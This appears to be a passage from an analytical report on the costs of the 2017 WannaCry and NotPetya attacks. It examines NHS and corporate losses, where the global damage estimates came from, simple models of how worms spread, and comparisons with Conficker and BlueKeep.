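Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at £5.9 million, with a margin of error from £3.6 million to £8.2 million, using the standard prices hospitals receive for each treatment. Some of this activity probably moved to other hospitals, so the NHS as a whole may have lost less. Some may also have taken place but gone unrecorded because the recording systems were down.

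Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in accident and emergency departments, but they could have missed an increase smaller than their margin of error. That margin was 0.1 deaths per trust per day, or about 20 deaths over the week across the infected trusts that had such departments. They describe mortality as a crude measure, and they could not have detected harm to someone whose cancer was diagnosed a month late.

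The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) gives a much higher estimate of the cost, £92 million.

| | During the attack | Aftermath, to June–July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost patient care | £19 million | £0 |
| IT support | £0.5 million | £72 million |

The £19 million comes from an assumption that WannaCry disrupted 1% of all NHS care for a week. Ghafur and colleagues measured less than a third of that, though they left out GP practices and the trusts that were disrupted but not infected. The £72 million, which makes up most of the total, is the department's guess at how much technical help organisations of various sizes needed. The department had only "a few anecdotal reports" of actual spending, and said that collecting proper data would cost the health service too much.

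In one of those reports, Barts Health, the trust that runs the Royal London, estimated its costs at about £4.8 million, including lost income and outside experts. Barts is one of the largest trusts in England and was among the worst affected. If the 80 disrupted trusts had spent the whole £72 million between them, the average would have been £900,000 each. That seems possible, but the £92 million estimate is rough, and the true cost could be anywhere in the tens of millions, perhaps more. If the estimate is roughly right, the NHS spent several times more on restoring its computers than it lost in patient care. According to the department, NHS England and the National Crime Agency, no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

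### Maersk, Merck and FedEx

NotPetya's corporate victims could not get their data back from the attackers, so they had to rebuild their systems. The time this took depended on what had survived and how much of their business they could run by hand.

The Danish shipping company Maersk is the best-documented case. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Maersk's technology chief, Adam Banks, says the company had installed the patch against EternalBlue. But it ran the Ukrainian tax software M.E.Doc on a server that was due to be moved, and an administrator with control of the whole network had logged in to that server the day before the attack. Those were the first credentials NotPetya found. Within seven minutes it had infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers and had almost nothing left to infect.

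At Maersk, NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 1,000 of the company's 1,200 applications. Maersk still controlled its ships, but it lost the systems for taking bookings, opening terminal gates and finding out what was in each container, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. Workers at its terminals in New York and New Jersey went back to paper.

To rebuild, Maersk needed its Active Directory, the Windows database that records every user and computer on a network and what each is allowed to do. Many servers around the world held copies and constantly updated one another, so any of them could replace one that failed. This protects a company well against a fire in one building, but it gave no protection against a program that wiped the servers all at once.

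One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline before NotPetya could reach it. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who reconstructed the attack for *WIRED* in 2018, placed the server in Ghana. BTW Media repeats his account but notes that it is not an official forensic report. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* quotes Maersk's head of security, Andy Powell, who put the server in Lagos, Nigeria. The two versions may come from the same journey. According to Greenberg, nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Two former members of Maersk's identity team also describe the rescue of a sole surviving copy on the podcast The Ransomware Files, so that part of the story seems reliable even if the server's location is uncertain.

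With this copy, Maersk could restart its core services. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. That is twice as many applications as Banks says the company had, so they must have defined the word differently. Business fell by only about 20% in that time, because employees handled the rest manually. Banks says that port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards, and that 95% of its containers arrived on time. He credits this to the company's decision to be open about what had happened. Maersk reported a cost of $250 million to $300 million, and Banks later spoke of $350 million in lost revenue.

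Maersk had an offline copy only by accident, but other companies can keep one deliberately. In Banks's view, a backup attached to the network no longer counts as a backup, and he recommended disconnecting copies in a weekly rotation. He also thought the company had given too many people permanent administrator rights. He guessed that NotPetya would have reached 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if staff had needed to request such rights for a limited time. His guess fits how the program spread. Unlike the MS17-010 patch, both measures would also work against an attack that used a different exploit.

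NotPetya interrupted manufacturing, research and sales at the American drug company Merck. A month later, Merck said it had restored most of its packaging and part of its drug formulation, but was not yet producing active ingredients in bulk. It could not make enough of its vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Merck borrowed doses from the US government's emergency stockpile.

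Merck lost about $670 million in 2017. The insurance magazine Leader's Edge gives a figure of $870 million. The difference matches the roughly $200 million in further sales that Merck expected to lose in 2018 while it worked through its backlog of orders, so the higher figure is probably the better measure of the total cost.

NotPetya hit FedEx through TNT Express, a European delivery company it had bought the year before. Six weeks after the attack, TNT's customers still faced delays in deliveries and invoices, and its staff were doing much of the work by hand. FedEx first disclosed a cost of $300 million and later $400 million. Verisk, which collects data for insurers, eventually put the impact at about $1 billion. Verisk's estimate may include some costs from FedEx's problems merging TNT into its own business, which NotPetya made worse but did not cause.

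### The eight companies in the New York Fed study

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compiles the reported losses of eight listed companies. To find victims, the US Federal Reserve economists searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles.

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Drugs | $670 million |
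| FedEx | Delivery | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Dictation software for hospitals | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |
| Total | | $1,817 million |

The companies did not all count the same things. Mondelez included $84 million for examining and restoring its networks, and the rest was lost sales. Beiersdorf's figure seems to consist largely of €35 million in sales that moved from one quarter to the next, which is a much smaller loss than never making those sales. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because an idle factory does not have to buy ingredients. None of the companies counted their customers' losses.

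WPP suffered little damage for a company of its size. Its systems were not fully integrated, which limited the damage because a worm that steals passwords can't use them on networks that don't accept them.

### Losses among the companies' customers

Crosignani and colleagues mainly studied the eight companies' customers. They used a commercial database of business relationships to find 233 companies that bought from the eight and 320 that sold to them. They compared each with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such connection.

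They give the example of two American medical equipment makers, one of which ships its goods with Maersk and the other with a rival, Evergreen Marine. If the first company's yearly profit falls from 6% of its assets to 5% after the attack, while the second's rises from 6% to 6.3%, the first has lost 1 percentage point and missed out on a gain of 0.3. The estimated effect of NotPetya is therefore 1.3 points. Comparing the two companies removes the effect of any change across the whole industry.

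Maersk's customers and Evergreen's had followed similar paths from 2014 to 2016, which is evidence that this method did not mistake an existing difference between them for damage from the attack. The comparison is also more reliable because the attack arrived through Ukrainian tax software, and a company's choice of shipping line had nothing to do with whether that line filed taxes in Ukraine.

The real estimate was also 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median company's yearly profit. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on companies that sold to the eight victims, perhaps because those companies could still deliver their goods or find other buyers. The losses also did not spread measurably to the customers' own customers.

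A customer's losses depended heavily on whether it could buy elsewhere. Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points of profit, while those with five or more showed no loss. Customers also lost more when the victim made something specialised, which the study judged by the victim's research spending. Companies with many suppliers may differ in other ways, such as having better managers, so the number of suppliers may not explain the whole gap. But it is a plausible explanation, since a manufacturer that already has an account with another shipping line, such as Evergreen, can quickly book with it instead.

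Within six months, a victim's customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the victim's industry than similar companies had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the victim. In the version of the study published in 2023, Crosignani and colleagues add that the new suppliers had stronger cyber-security. The customers used up cash and drew on existing credit from their banks, which charged them higher interest rates, but they did not cut jobs or investment. The economy was growing and credit was easy to get, so the same attack in a recession might have done more lasting damage.

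Having a second supplier is a broad form of adaptation because it helps against strikes and fires as well as worms. It costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. It also fails if both suppliers go down together, which is a greater risk with software than with fires. NotPetya stopped Maersk and TNT Express, which are in similar businesses, on the same day.

### How firm the $7.3 billion is

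Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost a combined $7.3 billion, four times what the eight victims reported, and call this figure conservative. The amount is much less certain than their finding that customers lost money at all.

The paper lists the inputs to the calculation but does not show the steps. Its tables of averages imply about 215 customers with combined assets of about $9.1 trillion and combined yearly profits of about $560 billion. Taking 1.3% of the profits gives $7.3 billion, so the paper's figure appears to come from this calculation. But the paper found a fall equal to 1.3% of *assets*, and 1.3% of $9.1 trillion is nearly $120 billion.

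A loss of $120 billion is not believable either. It would be more than ten times the usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, and would mean that a few weeks of trouble at eight suppliers wiped out a fifth of the yearly profits of some of the world's largest companies. The figure is probably too high because it applies an average to companies of very different sizes. The comparison gives a small manufacturer the same weight as a multinational, but being unable to ship goods for a month may cost the small company a quarter of its profit and barely affect the multinational. The largest quarter of the customers own about 80% of the assets, so any total depends almost entirely on how much they lost.

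Even without this problem, the estimate would be imprecise. The margin of error around 1.3 points runs from about 0.1 to 2.5, and if the dollar figure moved in proportion, it would range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The "four times" ratio also depends on the figure used for direct losses, and would fall to three if Verisk's $1 billion replaced FedEx's $400 million. The study gives good reason to think that the customers' losses were substantial and fell mostly on those with few alternatives, but it does not establish that they were four times the victims' own.

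### Where the global totals came from

News reports and academic papers often state that WannaCry cost $4 billion and NotPetya $10 billion. Cyence, a company that models cyber risks for insurers, produced the WannaCry estimate within days of the attack. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) described the figure as "potential costs" and added that other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. Later writers dropped these qualifications. Wheeler and Alderdice, for example, write that WannaCry cost "up to USD 4 billion" and link to the CBS article.

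Cyence itself did not stay with $4 billion.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Cyence | WannaCry: $4 billion |
| May 2017 | A security company in Florida | WannaCry: more than $1 billion in four days |
| June 2017 | Cyence | WannaCry and NotPetya together: $8 billion |
| July 2017 | Cyence | WannaCry: $8 billion; NotPetya: $850 million |
| August 2018 | White House assessment | NotPetya: more than $10 billion |

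*Tally of losses from WannaCry cyber attack reaches $1 billion* (Johnson, 2017) gives the Florida company's figure. *Second major cyber attack in two months disrupts businesses around world* (Reuters, 2017) gives Cyence's June estimate, and *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (Insurance Journal, 2017) gives its July estimates. In two months Cyence had doubled its figure for WannaCry, and it put NotPetya's damage at about a tenth of the new figure. Ranking WannaCry as the more damaging attack turned out to be wrong, since Merck alone later reported losses equal to most of Cyence's worldwide estimate for NotPetya.

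Little evidence is available to check the WannaCry totals. If the worm encrypted 300,000 computers, $4 billion would be about $13,000 per computer, far more than it costs to wipe and reinstall one, though lost business could conceivably account for the difference. The NHS was one of the worst-hit victims studied, and the government's estimate of its losses, £92 million, was worth roughly $120 million at the time, or 3% of $4 billion. More than 30 other victims would have to have lost as much to reach that total. A total of $1 billion seems at least as plausible.

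The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya has a better source but no published method. When the White House blamed Russia in February 2018, it said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018) and was "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018), but it gave no total. The $10 billion figure appeared six months later in Greenberg's article for *WIRED*, which attributed it to a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser during the attack, confirmed it to Greenberg. Outsiders don't know whether it includes losses among the victims' customers.

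Several people have tried to estimate the total by adding up known losses. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the security company Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion by late 2017 across the companies that had reported a figure. In 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that NotPetya and the accused officers' other malware had cost three victims nearly $1 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, an American research group, counted $4.9 billion, including Verisk's figure of $1 billion for FedEx. It assumed that companies which had published no figure had lost very little, because a large listed company would have had to disclose a serious loss. This is reasonable for a company like Merck, but private firms and government agencies had no such obligation.

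Ukraine's losses are the largest uncertainty because most of the infections were there. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts them at up to $560 million, using the upper end of a range of estimates for the effect on the country's economy, and describes this figure as probably too high. Even with Ukraine included, the losses of identified victims leave a large part of the $10 billion unaccounted for.

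Insurance estimates provide another partial check on the reported damage. Asia Insurance Review reported in 2018 that Property Claim Services, the Verisk unit that tracks large losses for insurers, put insured losses from NotPetya at $3 billion and expected them to rise. Most of this came from policies that did not mention cyberattacks, such as ordinary property insurance. Some insurers refused to pay. Zurich had insured Mondelez against damage to data and software but argued that NotPetya was an act of war, and the two companies spent years in court before they settled. Insured losses in these figures are therefore estimates of what policies might cover, which can be more than insurers paid.

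Numbers like these also change as people repeat them. Leader's Edge says the original Petya, fairly minor criminal ransomware from 2016, cost between $4 billion and $8 billion. Those are Cyence's two figures for WannaCry, so someone probably attached them to the wrong program. The Loop's *Surprising stats*, whose author used to run Property Claim Services, collected loss estimates for 21 large cyber incidents since 1998 and found that many came from popular media and corporate blogs.

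Known losses make it fairly certain that NotPetya cost at least $4 billion or $5 billion, and the total could be $10 billion if unreported losses were about as large as reported ones. The $4 billion estimate for WannaCry has no comparable support. WannaCry infected far more computers, but NotPetya probably cost more because it destroyed whole company networks and its victims included some of the world's largest businesses.

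## Models of what patching and the kill switch prevented

Researchers need a model of how worms spread to estimate how large the outbreak would have been if Microsoft had issued no patch, or if Hutchins had not registered the kill switch domain. Even a very simple model shows which facts matter most.

### A worm that tries random addresses

Suppose a worm looks for victims by trying internet addresses at random, as WannaCry did outside the local network. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. If *V* vulnerable machines are reachable, each attempt has a *V*/2³² chance of hitting one. An infected machine that makes *s* attempts a second therefore infects others at a rate of

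*r* = *sV*/2³² per second

while most of the vulnerable machines are still uninfected. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, used this equation to study how fast defenders would have to react to worms like Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 web servers in 2001.

With *V* = 1 million and *s* = 25, *r* is about 0.0058, and the number of infected machines doubles roughly every two minutes (ln 2 divided by *r*). These figures are illustrative, not measurements of WannaCry. Growth slows once the worm keeps hitting machines it has already infected. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, then

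d*i*/d*t* = *ri*(1 − *i*)

and the outbreak follows an S-shaped curve until it has reached every vulnerable machine.

| | Nobody has patched | Half have patched |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Doubling time at the start | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time from one infection to half the vulnerable machines | 40 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Final number infected | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

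Patching half the machines protects them and delays the infection of the rest by 35 minutes. The delay helps the unpatched machines only if someone stops the worm in that time.

Code Red was a real-world test of the link between *V* and speed, because it shut itself down on 19 July 2001 and started again on 1 August. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) estimated from one site's traffic that each infected server initially found 1.8 new victims an hour in July but only 0.7 in August. The code had not changed, so the number of vulnerable servers had presumably fallen by about 60%. This is a rough inference, because Moore and colleagues report that most of the servers took 16 days to become safe. The worm still spread after the patching, but more slowly.

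The equation works less well inside an office. WannaCry also tried every address on the local network, where it might find 100 vulnerable machines among 254 addresses. At 25 attempts a second, it would reach about ten of them each second, so its speed would depend on how long the exploit took to run. Patching half the machines would hardly delay it. Luck also matters early in an outbreak. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times, it infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but about 80% or more in the fastest five runs.

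### When patching stops a worm

To see when patching stops an outbreak altogether, suppose that owners disconnect or clean infected machines at a rate *c*, so that each machine spreads the worm for an average time of 1/*c*. At the start, the number of infected machines *I* changes according to

d*I*/d*t* = (*r* − *c*)*I*

and it falls only if *c* is greater than *r*. In other words, the worm dies out if each infected machine infects fewer than one other, on average, before its owner deals with it. If *r*₀ is the infection rate when nobody has patched, and a share *p* of machines then get the patch, the rate becomes *r*₀(1 − *p*). Patching stops the worm when

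*p* > 1 − *c*/*r*₀

In the example above, if nobody has patched and owners take an average of one hour to deal with an infected machine, each infected machine infects about 21 others. More than 95% of machines would need the patch to stop the worm. If owners take a day, the threshold is 99.8%.

Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Curve*, recommend the same rule to security teams as a rough guide. In their example, each infected machine would infect three others. Protecting 60% of machines reduces this number to 1.2, so the attack still grows, while protecting 70% reduces it to 0.9, so the attack shrinks. Their threshold is much lower than 95% because their attack is slow relative to the response. They warn that the rule assumes every machine is equally likely to contact every other, which is rarely true of a company network.

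Owners could also install the patch during the outbreak, but a worm may spread faster than the patch. Shakkottai and Srikant's *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* models an outbreak like Code Red in which computers download the patch from a fixed number of servers. Even with very fast servers, about 200,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines are infected within seven hours. If computers instead pass the patch to one another at up to twice the worm's speed, infections peak at around 1,000. The model assumes that every computer installs the patch as soon as it arrives, which companies in 2017 were reluctant to do. It also treats a patched machine as cured, but patching would not have decrypted the files of WannaCry's victims.

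### Models fitted to WannaCry

*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) estimated infection rates from recordings of WannaCry. The worm ran on an isolated network of 51 virtual machines, all with a version of Windows vulnerable to EternalBlue, and each outbreak began on one of them. The 15 recordings differed in how many searches the worm ran at once and how long it paused between them.

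In the standard epidemic model, a machine is susceptible, infected or recovered. Chernikova and colleagues added a dormant state, because the infected machines attacked at irregular intervals and sometimes paused. They scored each model on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and theirs scored best on 14 of the 15 recordings. The exception was the slowest version of the worm, which a model with an incubation period fitted far better.

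Their average estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 per time step for the infection rate and from 0.04 to 0.66 for the recovery rate. The time steps differed between recordings, so the rates are hard to compare, but dividing the infection rate by the recovery rate gives the number of machines that each infected machine would infect. This number is between 0.35 and 1.6, which is surprisingly low for a worm that spread worldwide in hours. The dormant state does not affect this number, because dormant machines eventually resume their attacks.

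These estimates are of little use for understanding the worldwide outbreak. The worm infected only five to ten machines in each recording, the margins of error were often nearly as large as the estimates, and in some recordings quite different combinations of rates fitted about equally well. The isolated network also blocked the worm's search of the internet. A machine counted as recovered once it stopped attacking, so the recovery rate does not measure how quickly an IT department would have cleaned it.

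The recordings are more useful as evidence that an unpatched machine could escape infection. The worm infected only 14% to 29% of the machines it contacted. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some may have been immune. Another possible reason is that EternalBlue often fails and WannaCry, as Kryptos Logic found, gave up on an address after five attempts. Either way, *V* was probably smaller than the number of unpatched machines.

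Models of this kind can do better with more data. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) used a year of records from a major antivirus company and found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and actual numbers of infected machines. But a rank correlation measures only how well the two orderings match, so a model that overestimated every outbreak tenfold could score just as well.

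### WannaCry without the patch

Gordon Woo of RMS, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, estimates that WannaCry infected about 400,000 computers, or 0.1% of the 400 million Windows 7 computers in use. He writes that it might have infected ten times as many without a patch, but does not show how he reached the tenfold figure.

The simplest route to it would be to assume that 90% of the machines had the patch, and that infections rise in proportion to the number without it. Andrew Coburn, a senior vice president at RMS, gave a similar share in a talk reported by Insurance Times. He said the patch had shielded 85% of users, which on the same assumption would mean just under seven times as many infections without it. (The article refers to users of "Windows v8", probably by mistake, since most victims used Windows 7.)

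But infections rise in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines only if the worm has time to reach them all. If Hutchins had still activated the kill switch after about seven hours, the worm's speed would have mattered too. Suppose WannaCry spread from one machine to 300,000 in those seven hours, doubling about every 23 minutes. If half the machines it could otherwise have infected had the patch, then without the patch it would have doubled about every 12 minutes. It could have passed 10 million machines in four and a half hours, if that many were within reach. The tenfold estimate could therefore be much too low, or too high if firewalls protected most of the machines anyway.

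Woo suggests that the Lazarus Group might have got EternalBlue through the Shadow Brokers' sale in January, more than two months before the patch. This is possible, but the group probably copied part of RiskSense's reconstruction of the exploit, which RiskSense could not have written without the public release. The group might have needed much longer working alone from a private copy. Woo also says the group got EternalBlue through the password the Shadow Brokers posted on 8 April, but that password opened an older archive. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue on 14 April. The mistake does not affect his estimate, since both dates are after the patch.

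RMS has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells insurers the models they use to prepare for larger attacks. Within days of the attack, it told them that 74% of cyber policies covered extortion (RMS, 2017). Insurers have good reason to study how a past event could have been worse, but they are not looking for ways it could have been milder. *A History of Near Misses*, a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, notes that companies selling cyber models mostly rely on the same historical data. Similar estimates from several of them are therefore weak confirmation.

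### Were most machines patched?

The RMS figures seem to conflict with the Qualys data, in which widespread patching began only after WannaCry, but Qualys tracked organisations, while RMS apparently counted all users. Windows normally updates home computers automatically, whereas companies often delay updates to test them.

RMS could be right about how many computers were patched in total even if companies had patched badly. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose that 240 million of the 400 million Windows 7 computers were in homes and 95% of those had the patch, while only 60% of the 160 million at work did. Then 81% of all the computers would have been patched, but 64 million work computers would not.

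The overall share of machines with the patch still exaggerates what the patch did against WannaCry. Most home computers are behind a router that rejects unexpected connections from the internet, so the worm could not have reached them even without the patch. The share of *reachable* machines with the patch matters more but is less certain. Rapid7 cited an estimate that up to 30% of Windows machines accepting SMB connections from the internet were vulnerable. If the patch protected all the others, its absence would have more than tripled the number of machines the worm could infect directly from the internet. Some of those others probably ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could not infect, so the increase may have been smaller. There is no comparable estimate for computers inside company networks.

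### WannaCry without the kill switch

Kryptos Logic wrote that, without the kill switch, WannaCry could plausibly have infected "well into the tens of millions or higher". If RMS is right that about 85% of users had the patch, roughly 60 million Windows 7 computers were unpatched. Infecting tens of millions would have meant reaching a large share of these, including many behind home routers and company firewalls, which would be near the upper limit of what was possible.

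The company's estimates also changed. Two weeks after the attack, it estimated that a few hundred thousand computers had been disrupted before Hutchins registered the domain. In June its chief executive, Salim Neino, told Congress that the number was 1 million to 2 million, according to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*. He added that the kill switch had since blocked 60 million infection attempts, which could have affected 10 million to 15 million computers. The company had earlier estimated that 2 million to 3 million computers were spared. The number spared could have risen between the two accounts, but the number disrupted on 12 May could not. The company also had a commercial interest, and its first account promoted its monitoring service and a forthcoming security product.

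The kill switch nevertheless probably prevented a lot of damage. A copy of WannaCry that reached the domain shut down without looking for other victims, so machines that were already infected or could not reach the domain found most of the computers that contacted the sinkhole after 12 May. If each new victim had also searched for others, the worm would have found many more. Since the sinkhole data suggest that it still exploited at least several hundred thousand computers, the number encrypted without the kill switch could easily have been in the millions.

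The number would also have depended on how people reacted. Without the kill switch, more administrators might have disconnected their networks or worked through the weekend to install the patch. Altered copies of WannaCry that ignored the kill switch were circulating by 14 May and provide a partial test of this. They spread for years, but researchers have not found that they infected tens of millions of computers. The test is far from perfect because these copies started two days late, when many owners had patched, and they encrypted nothing, so owners had less reason to notice or report them.

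Keeping the kill switch working also took effort because attackers, some using the Mirai network of hijacked devices, repeatedly flooded the servers behind its domain with traffic. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry could have started spreading again if the servers had failed during the first 48 hours.

### Why the credit cannot be divided

The benefits of the patch and the kill switch depend on each other. Suppose the worm in the earlier example makes only 2.5 attempts a second, starts from one machine, and meets a perfect kill switch after seven hours. The model gives these totals:

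| Machines infected | Kill switch after 7 hours | No kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has patched | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Half have patched | 1,500 | 500,000 |

The kill switch saves 300,000 machines if nobody has patched and almost 500,000 if half have, even though fewer machines are then at risk. This is because, without the patch, the worm infects most of its victims before anyone stops it. The patch saves 500,000 machines on its own and nearly 700,000 with the kill switch. Together they save 998,500, more than the sum of what each saves alone, so any division of the total between Microsoft and Hutchins would be arbitrary.

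The timing of the kill switch matters just as much. If half of all computers had been patched, a kill switch activated after 14 hours would save about 88,000 machines, but it would save practically none if nobody had patched.

*Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis*, by CyberCube, another company that models cyberattacks for insurers, shows the same difficulty. CyberCube removed WannaCry's limits one after another and estimated how many companies in the US cyber insurance market would have been affected. It estimated 3,300 if Microsoft had received no tip-off and issued its patch late, 4,500 if there had also been no kill switch, and 7,500 if there had also been no immediate fix. The kill switch therefore seems to account for 1,200 companies, but that number might have been higher or lower if CyberCube had removed the limits in a different order.

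RMS modeled WannaCry's cost by changing one condition at a time. Coburn put the actual cost at $0.5 billion and estimated that it would have been $3 billion without the kill switch, or $3 billion to $6 billion if the worm had struck two months earlier, just before the patch. By these estimates, the patch was at least as valuable as the kill switch, but the figures depend heavily on how much damage each infection does. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes a much higher estimate by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who roughly calculated what the worst plausible Windows worm would cost the United States.

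The patch probably prevented more of WannaCry's potential damage than the kill switch did. Without the patch, the worm might have spread fast enough to infect most of the machines within reach before Hutchins found a copy. But the kill switch was often the only thing that saved the files of companies that had not patched. It also gave them 46 days to install the patch before NotPetya.

### What NotPetya adds

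NotPetya had no kill switch, yet Coburn counted only about 2,000 infections in organisations, across 65 countries. It did not try random internet addresses, so it could reach only the networks of M.E.Doc's users and others connected to them. In the model, *V* was small because the attackers designed it this way, and most of the world's unpatched computers were never at risk. NotPetya's low count therefore does not mean that WannaCry would have stopped by itself.

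Patching also gave the networks it reached less protection against NotPetya than against WannaCry. Flowerday and colleagues define *p* as the share of machines that are effectively protected by any means, including good password control. In the hypothetical office with 99 of 100 computers patched, *p* was 99% against WannaCry but zero against NotPetya once the malware had found the administrator's password.

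If Microsoft is right that companies had rushed to patch because of WannaCry, then WannaCry made NotPetya less damaging, and a model that treats the attacks as separate events would leave out that effect.

Damage also varied widely between companies. Coburn said NotPetya disabled 51% of the devices on the infected networks at Maersk, but only 1% at the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maersk's technology chief described a greater loss, which took seven minutes. A kill switch activated after seven hours, as WannaCry's was, would have been too late to help Maersk.

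## Comparison with other flaws and stolen state tools

EternalBlue was a working exploit built by a state agency, and anyone could download it and put it into a worm a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw. The 2017 attacks alone cannot show how much each of these features mattered, because all of them were present at once. Other cases lacked one or more of them. Those cases also differ in year, target and attacker, so no comparison isolates a single feature, but together they make some explanations for the damage more plausible than others.

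### Conficker

Conficker, a Windows worm, did not depend on a stolen state tool. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft issued an emergency patch, MS08-067, for a flaw that attackers could reach over SMB and were already using against a few targets. Working exploit code was public within days, and Conficker began spreading through the flaw in November, about four weeks after the patch.

By mid-January 2009 the Finnish security company F-Secure estimated that Conficker had infected almost nine million computers. F-Secure reached this number indirectly, by adding up each infected machine's count of the others it had infected, but even a third of it would be far more than WannaCry encrypted. At about the same time, Qualys found that roughly 30% of the computers it scanned still lacked the patch 80 days after its release, so slow patching was not new in 2017. Missing patches do not explain every infection,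 though, because from late December 2008 Conficker also spread through USB sticks and by guessing passwords.

Most of these infections did little damage, and the worm did not encrypt or wipe files. Some victims still had large bills, and Manchester City Council put its costs at £1.5 million. The worm's operators wanted to control a network of computers. The early versions looked for instructions at 250 new web domains a day, and a coalition of companies and researchers registered the domains in advance to keep the operators from using them. The operators responded with a version that chose from 50,000 domains a day, and in April 2009 they used some of the machines to send spam and sell fake antivirus software. Six years after the outbreak, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology still counted about a million infected machines and found that national clean-up campaigns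 had made no visible difference.

A worm could therefore spread at least as widely as WannaCry without help from an intelligence agency. The Shadow Brokers' leak may still have made a difference. Most computers in 2008 ran Windows XP, which had weaker protections against this kind of attack, so a competent programmer could build an exploit fairly quickly by studying the patch. Doing the same for MS17-010 would have taken more skill.

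The NSA also had an exploit for Conficker's flaw, called EclipsedWing, and the Shadow Brokers published it alongside EternalBlue. By then the patch was more than eight years old and few vulnerable computers remained. Nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with EclipsedWing.

### BlueKeep and the outbreak that never came

BlueKeep is a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people control a computer from elsewhere. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported it to Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 May 2019. Microsoft warned the same day that a worm could use the flaw to spread as WannaCry had, and it also offered patches for Windows XP and Server 2003, which it no longer supported. Microsoft repeated the warning two weeks later. On 4 June the NSA published its own advisory urging administrators to patch, something it had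 not done for EternalBlue.

Many owners of exposed machines ignored the warnings. Robert Graham scanned the internet in late May and found about 950,000 vulnerable computers. BitSight's count fell by only 17% between 31 May and 2 July. In November 2020, a year and a half after the patch, Kopriva still found about 245,000 through Shodan, roughly the highest estimate of how many Windows machines were open to EternalBlue from the internet when WannaCry struck. A BlueKeep worm could have started from many exposed machines at any time in those 18 months, so patching of these machines cannot explain why no such worm appeared. The warnings may have worked better inside company networks, which internet scans cannot reach.

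A better explanation is that most attackers never had a reliable exploit. Several security companies wrote one within weeks but kept it private. The first public exploit that could take control of a machine was added to Metasploit on 6 September, 115 days after the patch. One of its authors was the RiskSense analyst who had helped to reconstruct EternalBlue. It worked on only two versions of Windows. Its user also had to specify what kind of real or virtual machine the target was, and a wrong guess usually crashed the target. A worm has no user to make that choice. After the release, Microsoft saw Remote Desktop crashes rise from about 10 a day to about 100, probably because people were trying the exploit and failing.

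In late October, Kevin Beaumont's honeypots began to crash too. Marcus Hutchins examined the data from one of them and found traces of the Metasploit exploit and a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers seem to have worked through a list of vulnerable addresses, and there was no sign of a worm.

BlueKeep was also less suitable for a worm than the flaw EternalBlue exploited. Remote Desktop is switched off by default, so a worm inside an office would have found few other computers to attack, whereas most office computers accept SMB connections. Some machines also required a password before a connection could reach the flawed code. Criminals could often break in through Remote Desktop by guessing a password, as they had for years. The BlueKeep case fits the view that the NSA's finished exploit made the attacks of 2017 much easier, but doesn't prove it, because even a reliable BlueKeep exploit might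 have caused a smaller outbreak than those of 2017.

### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft issued MS17-010, WikiLeaks began to publish files from the CIA's hacking unit under the name Vault 7. The first batch contained 8,761 documents and files, mostly pages from an internal website where developers kept notes. WikiLeaks said it was holding back usable attack code. Over the next few months it published manuals for many of the tools, and the source code for Marble, a program that disguises malware to make it harder to trace but cannot break into a computer. In November it added the source code for Hive, which also cannot break into computers but controls malware on those already compromised.

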